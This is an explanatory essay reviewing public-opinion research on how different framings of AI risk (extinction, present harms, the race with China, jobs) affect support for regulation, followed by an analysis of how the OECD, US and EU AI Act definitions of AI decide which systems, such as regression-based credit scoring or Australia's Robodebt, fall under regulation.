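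Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults in the poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

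Support for regulation is also high. In June 2026 an advocacy group asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, and they preferred standards by 78 to 8 per cent, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative offered. When the alternative was safety standards, 21 per cent chose a ban on more powerful systems, but 63 per cent chose a temporary ban when the alternative was no rules.

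*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who considered AI a high risk were more likely to support regulating it. This does not show that making people more worried would increase their support, because some people may be cautious about new technology in general, which would explain both opinions.

### The distraction argument

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that such warnings distract from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. A *Nature* editorial that year urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*. Bender and Hanna made a similar argument in *Scientific American*.

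The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms assumes that such talk changes something, such as public concern or the flow of money, and that this change reduces the attention present harms receive. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both assumptions. For example, talk of extinction may not have caused the surge of investment in AI, because the release of ChatGPT could explain both. Even if it did, more investment would not necessarily distract anyone from present harms. But the paper accepts that technology executives could cause a distraction by resisting regulation while recommending that companies regulate themselves.

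### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Public concern is the easiest part of the distraction argument to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third, a total of 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

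The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines about AI in the style of the New York Times, so that the items differed in content but not in tone. One group read five items about existential risks, a second read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing.

Participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely and how serious people thought a harm was, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study included all three questions.

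Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Question about present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
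| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low *p* value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its *p* value is below 0.05, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their *p* values because they were testing many hypotheses. If talk of extinction distracted people, the changes in the table should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, but only the first is statistically significant.

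The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. On its own, it would be some evidence of distraction, since people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. But the drop did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random.

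Participants in the third study also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Concern about present harms therefore seems less fragile than the distraction argument implies.

### What critics can still say

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent decrease in concern, but this does not prove that there was none. They could have tested more directly whether a decrease was absent by using Bayes factors, which Hou and colleagues used.

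Participants who rate each risk separately can also say they are very worried about all of them. Attention is limited, so a better test would make participants rank the risks or divide a fixed budget between them. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings, but their published test of the distraction argument uses the ratings.

Critics can also argue that the distraction happens in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a regulator with ten investigators could move five from biased hiring software to catastrophic risks while the public remained equally worried about both. Testing this would require records of budgets and staff rather than a survey.

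In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said that talking about long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

### Longer and more concrete warnings

Longer texts can have larger effects than five headlines. Hou and colleagues, who also compared human-like and plain language, gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society, including a passage suggesting that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. They report that the excerpts substantially changed people's views of AI and led them to describe it in more human-like terms. However, the articles contained arguments and facts that were probably new to some readers, so the effect was not due to emphasis alone.

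*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of 89 people who attended a lecture at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50 to 70 per cent, while the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from bands 20 points wide, so the median could move only in large steps. The audience had chosen to attend, and the poll had no comparison group.

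Who gives the warning may matter too. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran "dial tests", in which people continuously record their reactions to a message as they hear it. The first version of the message relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. According to *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), it was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second version replaced these warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and was much more persuasive. But news of the incident had spread between the two rounds, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so the change of message may not explain the whole difference.

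Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that people avoid thinking about death and do not see themselves in stories about the end of humanity. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, and a summary from the Centre for Future Generations, which helped write the paper, singles out the risks to jobs and children. This is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider present harms more likely. The advice concerns which messages will mobilise people and does not establish which risk is greater.

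### The race with China

American politicians often describe AI as a race with China to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. The same description can also be used to argue for regulation, because a race might lead to war or careless development.

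Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested both uses of the frame in an early experiment, published in 2019. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, they first told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. One group then read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. A second read a warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Musk. A third read the same warning with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. The control group read no article.

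Only the warning with Musk's quotation had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment in AI by 27 per cent. It also made people more likely to see investment and cooperation with China as alternatives. Across the whole sample, views on the two policies were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so most people apparently saw no conflict between them. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect, perhaps because the introduction given to everyone already mentioned the race. Because of that introduction, the experiment cannot show how people would have answered without any mention of a race.

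These results may no longer hold, because AI was a much less prominent worry at the time. In the same survey, Americans on average put the likelihood of harmful consequences of AI at 45 per cent, the joint lowest of 15 global risks, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*.

More recent polls ask voters to choose between regulation and beating China. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if this might give China the lead. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even with this trade-off in the question. A March 2025 poll of 2,299 registered voters had similar results when the question gave a milder drawback, that American companies would become less competitive.

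This need not conflict with RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. RAND asked people to rate the importance of leadership from 0 to 10, and they could give a high rating without giving anything up. People can want their country to lead and still prefer safety when they have to choose. Views also differ by party. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

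The race frame may have influenced officials more than voters, which a survey of the public would not detect. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how policy circles in Washington adopted the idea, after ChatGPT appeared, that the first country to build very advanced AI would gain lasting dominance. The Biden administration responded by restricting China's access to chips.

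### Military uses

People who think AI is risky may still support its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Researchers described six military uses of AI that differed in how lethal they were and how much control people kept. Respondents who thought AI was beneficial were substantially more supportive of these uses. So were respondents who thought it was risky, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

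Some people may believe that a dangerous technology is also powerful, and not want their enemies to be the only ones who have it. If so, a warning meant to build support for restraint could instead build support for military investment. However, the survey measured opinions people already held, so an experiment that raised the perceived risk might not have the same result.

### Jobs and the environment

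In early 2026, 41 per cent of employed Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. Two years earlier, Zhang and Anil Menon had tested whether a closer forecast date makes people more worried. They told three groups that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many occupations, from software engineering to nursing, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. They gave a fourth group no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) summarises the results for the 2,440 participants.

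When the researchers combined the groups that read about the three dates, they found a modest rise in worry. But only the group that read about 2060 was significantly more worried than the control group, possibly because the later date seemed more believable. Support for retraining, a universal basic income and other policies was essentially unchanged in every group. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to reliably detect an effect on policy preferences of about 0.16 standard deviations but not a much smaller one.

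All three messages that gave a date were about jobs, so the experiment tested the effect of urgency, not whether jobs are a more persuasive subject than extinction. It was also run in March 2024, when fewer people had seen AI do that work.

Framing can change policy preferences in other cases. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, lowered their support for regulation and raised their support for subsidies to help people adopt AI. When most people already want regulation, a reassuring message can reduce support more than a warning can increase it.

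### "Superintelligence" and "AI"

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. Nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove the AI was safe. Two-thirds thought advanced AI without proper safeguards was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity", according to the institute's later summary.

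These figures are high, but the survey did not ask a comparable group the same questions about plain "AI". They also cannot be compared with AP-NORC's 64 per cent, because wanting a pause is different from thinking development is too fast. A proper test would randomly assign people to otherwise identical questions about either "superhuman AI" or "AI". Even then, any difference might not be due to wording alone, because people might reasonably want stricter rules for a more powerful system. This gap in the evidence has mattered more since September 2026, when the US government ordered its agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".

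### How long the effects last

Hoes and Gilardi, Menon and Zhang, and Hou and colleagues all measured opinions in a single session, so nobody knows whether their participants held the same views a week later. Research by Alexander Coppock and colleagues found that newspaper opinion pieces on other political subjects had long-lasting effects on public opinion. Zhang and Dafoe cited this research when they suggested testing opinion pieces about AI.

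A single-session experiment can overstate the lasting effect of one article and understate the effect of constant news coverage. If the effect of a message halved every week, Hoes and Gilardi's increase of 0.28 points would shrink to 0.07 after two weeks and to less than 0.02 after four. But if people read a similar message every week, and each one added another 0.28 points, the effect just after each new message would approach 0.56 points. To measure how quickly the effect fades, researchers would have to question the same participants again after a few weeks, along with a control group.

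Outside experiments, people also hear counterarguments, which could affect how they judge the risks. In the autumn of 2026, for example, Americans heard leaders of AI companies call for a slowdown and President Trump reject one. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an AI-written summary of a survey of about 570 people, reports that participants who read arguments for existential risk together with counterarguments lowered their estimates of the risk more often than they raised them. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of only 1.3 per cent. The results also depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons.

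## How a legal definition decides which systems are covered

Legislators who regulate AI have to decide which systems the law covers, and they do this through its statutory definition. Whether a product is covered can depend on how it works, but not on what the company calls it. A lender cannot escape a law on AI by renaming its software "analytics", and a kettle is not covered just because its box says "AI-powered".

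### The definition as a gate

A statute imposes no obligations for a system that falls outside its legal definition, however much harm the system does, although other laws may still apply. Systems that meet the definition are subject to further tests, usually of what people use them for and how risky that use is.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has several such tests. It bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It lists "high-risk" uses, including credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits, and requires the makers of these systems to manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. Chatbots must let users know they are dealing with a machine. For most other systems, the Act requires little beyond steps to train staff. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition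 of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements.

A definition that is too narrow is therefore harder to correct than one that is too broad, because the tests of use can still exempt a harmless program, but nothing later in the law can cover a harmful one that the definition excludes. CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, argued that a broad definition was key to the Act's success, and that letting the EU's AI Office tailor the rules to particular sectors and uses would improve it. The Dutch government made a good case against a broad definition in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a compilation of comments from 17 national governments. It pointed out that the draft's high-risk areas were broad too, so a broad definition could burden small firms whose algorithms endangered hardly anyone.

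### Three definitions compared

The OECD adopted a definition of AI in its 2019 principles and revised it in November 2023. The definition is not law, but American and European legislators both used much of its wording. The US definition, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, became law on 1 January 2021 as section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. It is part of an act that coordinates federal AI research, and President Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy also adopted it. Meeting the US definition creates few duties for private companies, so it matters much less than meeting the one in Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act.

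All the versions require a machine-based system whose outputs can influence its surroundings. They differ on other points.

| | OECD, 2019 | US law, 2021 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| How it gets from input to output | "Makes" outputs | Builds models by automated analysis and uses "model inference" | "Infers" how to generate outputs | "Infers" how to generate outputs |
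| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Also content | Also content |
| Autonomy | Varying levels | Not mentioned | Varying levels | Varying levels |
| Learning after release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Varies between systems | Optional |

The phrase "human-defined objectives" suits a program whose goal someone has written down, such as winning at chess, better than it suits a chatbot. The OECD says it changed the phrase because a model such as ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback. The US text still has the old phrase, so a lawyer could argue that it leaves such models out. The argument would be weak, since developers do choose what to train a model for.

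Adding "content" made it clear that the definition covers systems that produce text, images or video. The OECD considers content technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, so the new word clarified the definition more than it widened it.

"Infers" is the most important word and the hardest to define. The OECD says a system infers when it takes input from its environment and runs it through one or more models and algorithms to produce an output. For example, a neural network takes the pixels of a picture and identifies what the picture shows. But the OECD also counts rules as a form of input, so its explanation could cover much ordinary software. European legislators used the same word but explained it more narrowly, so two nearly identical definitions can cover different systems.

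The American text has a similar effect, but through different wording. Its first sentence would cover almost any program that makes a recommendation, but its second describes AI systems as perceiving an environment, turning what they perceive into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and using those models to suggest options. In 2021 Portugal quoted a longer OECD wording in which the analysis could be automated "or manually" done. That would include a model people had built by hand, such as the rules of an expert system. The US text does not include "or manually", so it seems to favour systems that learn from data.

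### How the European definition changed

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft defined an AI system as software that used at least one technique listed in Annex I and generated outputs such as predictions or decisions. The listed techniques included machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, and statistical approaches. The draft would have let the Commission update the list without new legislation.

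A list of techniques is easy to apply, because a developer usually knows which ones a program uses. But this list was extremely broad. It would have covered an Excel sheet with a statistical formula, according to *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that investigates automated decisions.

That autumn, national governments objected through the Council of the EU, where they negotiate legislation. Austria complained that the draft would classify "almost any modern software code as an AI application". Estonia wanted the definition to cover only the more complicated uses of machine learning. Slovakia asked for one practical example of a true AI system that used only the statistical techniques on the list. Portugal noticed that the definition was circular, because it defined AI by a list of "artificial intelligence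 techniques" without giving a criterion for what counted as one.

Czechia and Poland wanted to remove regression, a statistical method that finds how strongly each of several factors is related to an outcome. Czechia argued that such methods did not pose the same kind of risks as complex autonomous systems. Poland argued that they belonged to data science and were not AI techniques. Poland's argument is about what the name should cover rather than about risk, and a method can be dangerous whatever field it belongs to.

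That summer, according to AlgorithmWatch, Commission staff were already telling operators of public-sector systems that expert systems were not AI, although the draft listed them. In October a Commission press officer said that AI was involved when "a mathematical or algorithmic specification is intractable". AlgorithmWatch asked about software that Austria's employment agency had used to score jobseekers' prospects from about a dozen variables, including age, gender and nationality. The press officer would not give a final opinion but said the software fell under the definition, because a regression on past data had produced its weights. AlgorithmWatch had found that the French welfare agency's payment software, with millions of lines of hand-written code, could automatically create debts that people did not owe. That software would not be AI on the Commission's new interpretation.

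Slovenia, which chaired the Council's meetings at the time, offered a compromise in November. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) kept the list but added that a system had to work out how to achieve its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling". This was meant to exclude "traditional software systems that are normally not considered as artificial intelligence". The ordinary meaning of the name was thus helping to decide which systems the law would cover. The compromise covered more than machine learning, although AlgorithmWatch, which had seen an earlier version, reported that the Council wanted to cover nothing else.

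Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now objected that a law limited to machine learning might push companies towards expert systems. That would undermine the EU's goal of encouraging the use of AI without necessarily making the people affected safer.

Czechia took over the chair in July 2022 and wrote the version that governments approved that December. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) deleted the annex and limited AI to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Statistical approaches, which Czechia had criticised the year before, were no longer a separate category. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), a system also had to operate with "elements of autonomy" and infer how to achieve its objectives. BusinessEurope, which represents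 employers, called the more focused definition "highly positive".

The European Parliament preferred the OECD's approach. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* reports that several political groups and industry organisations had asked for this. Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* describes the result as closer to what conservatives wanted, since members on the left had pressed for a broader definition. Yet Parliament's text contained no list of techniques and did not mention inference, so read literally it covered more software than the Council's. The law firm newsletter *EU AI Act* (Morgan Lewis, 2023) reported that industry was still worried that simple spreadsheet calculations might be covered.

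Parliament and the Council agreed that the definition should be in the main text. IAPP's *Europe's rulebook for artificial intelligence takes shape* explains that they thought it too fundamental for the Commission to alter on its own. It also quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who welcomed Parliament's wording because it recognised that some AI systems are not given specific objectives.

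The OECD published its revision on 8 November 2023, while the two sides were still negotiating, a time chosen partly to help align the definitions. Karathanasis (2023), in *Defining AI Systems*, credits the new wording to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and notes that "infer", "input", "content" and "adaptiveness" were missing from Parliament's version. The final Act includes all four ideas, so the OECD achieved the alignment it wanted.

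Governments that feared the Act would cover ordinary software got an exclusion in its preamble. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" (European Commission, *Recital 12*). This is close to what Czechia requested in 2021, when it asked the EU to leave out simple systems with unchanging algorithms set by people. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and Article 3(1) does not contain this exclusion.

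### The Commission's guidelines

The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025. Four days later the European Commission approved draft guidelines on how to read it, and formally adopted them on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They divide the definition into seven elements, six of which exclude very little.

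The system must be machine-based, which includes quantum computers and even biological systems that can compute. It needs some autonomy, which it has if a person types something in and it produces an output that nobody exactly specified. It "may" adapt after release, so adapting is optional. Its objectives can be explicit, such as a quantity the developer has told it to maximise, or implicit in its training data. Its outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, though the Commission accepts that software without AI can also produce predictions and recommendations. Those outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment, such as a robot arm or a flow of data. A payroll program, which McCarthy's group did not count as thinking in the 1950s, could arguably meet all six conditions.

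The remaining element, inference, mostly determines which systems are covered. The European Commission looks for it in how developers built a system as well as in how the system runs. Machine learning counts, whether a spam filter learns from labelled emails, a program groups chemical compounds without any labels, or a robot arm learns to grasp by trial and error. Systems that draw conclusions from facts and rules encoded by specialists also count, including early expert systems for medical diagnosis. Mycin, with its 600 rules about infections, would therefore be an AI system under EU law.

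People wrote all of Mycin's rules, however, and the recital excludes systems that follow rules written solely by people. Mycin probably still counts as AI because its inference engine selected which rules to combine and so reached conclusions that nobody had written down, whereas a payroll program follows fixed steps. This distinction is hard to apply. The guidelines also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from expert systems that count as AI.

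The Commission excludes several kinds of software, some of which it admits can infer "in a narrow manner". Basic data processing is the easiest exclusion to justify. A database that finds every customer who bought a product last month follows fixed instructions, and a dashboard that charts sales without recommending anything only displays data.

The Commission's guidelines also exclude classical heuristics, or programmed rules of thumb. The Commission's example is a chess program that searches through moves without having learned from data. Such programs were among the best-known products of AI for decades. The exclusion conflicts with another part of the guidelines, which lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that make a system AI.

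The Commission excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, even if the system technically uses machine learning. One such rule is to forecast tomorrow's temperature as last week's average. Read literally, the exclusion would also exempt a complex neural network for screening job applicants if it predicted no better than an average, though the Commission almost certainly did not intend to exempt products for performing poorly.

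The general reason given for these exclusions is that the systems have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. But the Act does not require an AI system to be able to adjust after release. A large language model that never changes after training is undoubtedly an AI system, so a limited ability to adjust cannot by itself put a program outside the definition.

### The dispute over regression

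The passage on regression matters most in practice, because lenders, insurers and public agencies use regression to make decisions about people. Suppose a lender estimates the probability *p* that a customer will not repay a loan from *m*, the number of payments the customer missed last year:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>3 − 0.9*m*</sup>)

The probability is about 5 per cent for a customer who missed no payments and about 23 per cent for one who missed two. This is logistic regression, a version of the method for outcomes that either happen or do not. A computer found the numbers 3 and 0.9 by adjusting them until the formula matched the lender's past loans as closely as possible. That fits the Commission's account of supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples and applies what it learned to new cases.

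The guidelines nevertheless exclude systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". On a narrow reading, this covers only tools that make other calculations faster. The Commission's examples support that reading. They include machine learning that speeds up weather simulations and a system that allocates satellite bandwidth, neither of which judges people. On a wide reading, regression itself is excluded. The guidelines' next sentence supports this reading, because it says that "those models" can infer but describes them as no more than basic data processing.

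The wide reading contradicts what the Commission's spokesperson said in 2021 about the Austrian jobseeker scores. It would also defeat part of the Act's purpose, because legislators put credit scoring on the high-risk list and regression has long been a standard way to do it.

The Commission suggests that long-established use may be a sign that a system only does basic data processing. But a method's age is a poor guide to what it can do or how much harm it can cause. Banks were reading cheques with neural networks in the 1990s, and expert systems are older still, yet the Commission counts both as AI. If long use took a method out of the definition, the "AI effect", people's habit of no longer calling something AI once it works, would become part of the law.

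A reasonable argument for leaving regression out is that many of the Act's duties are meant for opaque or unpredictable systems. Anyone can see from the lender's formula how much a missed payment matters, whereas nobody can read a large neural network in this way. But a transparent formula can still be unfair. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Austrian scores, which also used weighted variables, discriminated against women.

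The origin of the numbers also matters, perhaps more than it should. If an experienced loan officer had chosen 3 and 0.9, a person would have written the whole rule and the recital would exclude it, even though the program and every customer's result would be the same. An inspector could not tell from running the software whether the Act applied, and would have to find out how someone arrived at the two numbers.

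The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended many parts of the Act in July 2026 but left Article 3(1) as it was, so the matter remains unsettled. It changed the later tests instead, narrowing the meaning of "safety component", which helps to decide whether AI in a product is high-risk, and banning systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. It also postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lenders therefore have more time before the uncertainty affects them. The European Commission says in *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* that it will update the guidelines as necessary, so it could clarify the passage without new legislation.

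### Four systems under the three definitions

Four ordinary systems show how much the definitions differ. The credit score is the one just described. The benefits calculator applies rules that programmers copied from legislation, such as reducing a payment by 50 cents for every dollar of income above a limit. The spreadsheet forecasts next month's sales as the average of the last three months. The chatbot runs on a large language model. The last column lists the main duties the EU's Act would impose on each system if it counted as AI.

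| System | OECD, 2023 | US law | EU AI Act | EU duties if covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score from logistic regression | Yes | Yes | Disputed | High-risk duties |
| Hand-coded benefits calculator | Arguable | Probably not | No | High-risk duties |
| Spreadsheet forecast | Arguable | Probably not | No | Very few |
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Telling users it is AI |

The credit score clearly fits the OECD and US definitions. A computer built the model by automated analysis of data, and the lender uses it to predict whether a customer will repay. The score's status in Europe is doubtful only because of the Commission's passage on regression.

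The benefits calculator makes decisions for a purpose that people have defined, so it would satisfy the OECD's 2019 wording and the first sentence of the US text. It probably fails the second sentence because it does not build a model of anything. It would meet the OECD's 2023 wording only if following a list of rules counts as inferring. In Europe the recital excludes it, unless its developers put the same rules into an expert system and used an inference engine to choose between them, which would not change the claimant's payment.

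A spreadsheet that forecasts sales from an average would have been AI under the EU's 2021 draft AI Act, if an average counts as a statistical approach. Companies worried a good deal about cases like this, but the Act would have required little of the spreadsheet's makers even if it had covered them, because forecasting sales is not a high-risk use. A spreadsheet that ranked job applicants would have faced stricter requirements, and it would have been more sensible to regulate.

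The chatbot is the easiest system to classify. The US definition does not mention content, but a language model works by predicting the next piece of text, so its output is a prediction.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm software can do without any advanced technique. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to look for welfare recipients it had overpaid. The central calculation was a division, although the nickname suggests a robot.

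Australians on benefits reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held annual totals. When the two did not match and the person had not supplied payslips or other details, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job, claim benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly report no income. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights. The system would count A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits, and the government would demand money back.

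In 2021 an Australian Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report. It heard from families who linked the debts to relatives' suicides.

The EU's definition would almost certainly not have covered Robodebt. People had written the averaging rule, so the recital would exclude it, and the Commission's guidelines specifically exclude simple averages from the Act. The US definition probably would not have covered it either, because the system did not build a model by automated analysis. Robodebt fits the OECD's 2019 wording, since it was a machine-based system that produced decisions for a human-defined purpose. Whether it fits the 2023 wording is as arguable as it is for the benefits calculator.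 The EU's 2021 draft might have covered it as a statistical approach, but governments worked hardest to remove that part of the list.

Supporters of a narrow definition can reasonably answer that Robodebt needed no law on AI, because Australian social security law already forbade what the government was doing. Officials had also received legal advice in 2014 that averaging was unlawful, so another set of rules might not have stopped them. But under existing law, the scheme took about four years to end, and the people affected had to prove that the debts were wrong. The EU's high-risk duties apply before a system is released. A requirement to test for accuracy would very likely have exposed the error, since anyone with irregular work could have shown why the average was misleading.

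Robodebt is also a counterexample to Czechia's claim that simple methods carry less risk. Its simplicity made it easy to apply to hundreds of thousands of people, and the harm came from the power of the agency that used it. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits, and Robodebt was such a system. A law that applied the same list to all automated decisions, without defining AI, would have covered it.

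## Laws that avoid defining AI

Legislators can regulate software such as Robodebt without deciding whether it is AI. They can base a rule on the decision the software helps make, the amount of computing its developers used, or how well it performs in a test. Governments have tried all three approaches, and companies can avoid each in a different way.

### The case against using the word

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) argues that lawmakers should decide which risks they want to reduce and then describe the systems that cause them, rather than use the term "AI" to define what a regulation covers. A road safety law, for example, can address unsafe driving without settling whether a partly self-driving car is a robot.

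Schuett, a legal scholar, derived six requirements for a legal definition from European and American constitutional principles and from good legislative practice. A definition should include all systems that need regulating and exclude those that don't. It should also be precise, understandable to non-experts, easy to apply with the information they usually have, and flexible enough to remain usable as technology changes. Precision is partly a matter of fairness. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning".

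Schuett compared defining AI in a law with three alternatives. A law can instead name a technique, such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It can also name a use, such as facial recognition, or a capability, such as making decisions without a person.

| Does the definition meet the requirement? | "AI" | Technique | Use | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out what needs no regulation | No | No | Yes | No |
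| Includes everything that needs it | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Easy to apply | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Most definitions of AI cover programs that play games, which hardly need regulating. Some also leave out dangerous systems. For example, a definition that requires a system to achieve its goals excludes a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians. Other scholars reply that courts interpret vague words all the time. Schuett answers that "AI" is vaguer than most, and that relying on the courts only changes who has to solve the problem.

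Schuett concedes that these verdicts are subjective, and finds that none of the alternatives covers everything that needs regulation. The article therefore recommends combining them. Its example is a law on facial recognition systems trained on labelled data and used by police. Combining conditions makes a law more precise, but each added condition also excludes some systems. A police force could avoid this law by buying a system trained without labels.

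After the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, Schuett revised the article and called the term "AI" an "empty shell" in the proposal, presumably included for communications purposes. This was a fair description at the time, because the draft's scope was determined by a list of techniques in one annex and a list of high-risk uses in another. But legislators later deleted the list of techniques, so the definition itself now has to separate AI from other software. The dispute over regression is an example of the vagueness that worried Schuett.

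### What researchers and policymakers mean by AI

A shared definition is harder to write because researchers and policymakers tend to think of AI differently. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 98 AI researchers in one study and 86 in another, and analysed 40 policy documents from governments, companies and other organisations. About two-thirds of the researchers in the second survey preferred definitions that described systems as reasoning correctly or achieving goals. In the policy documents, 57 per cent of definitions emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

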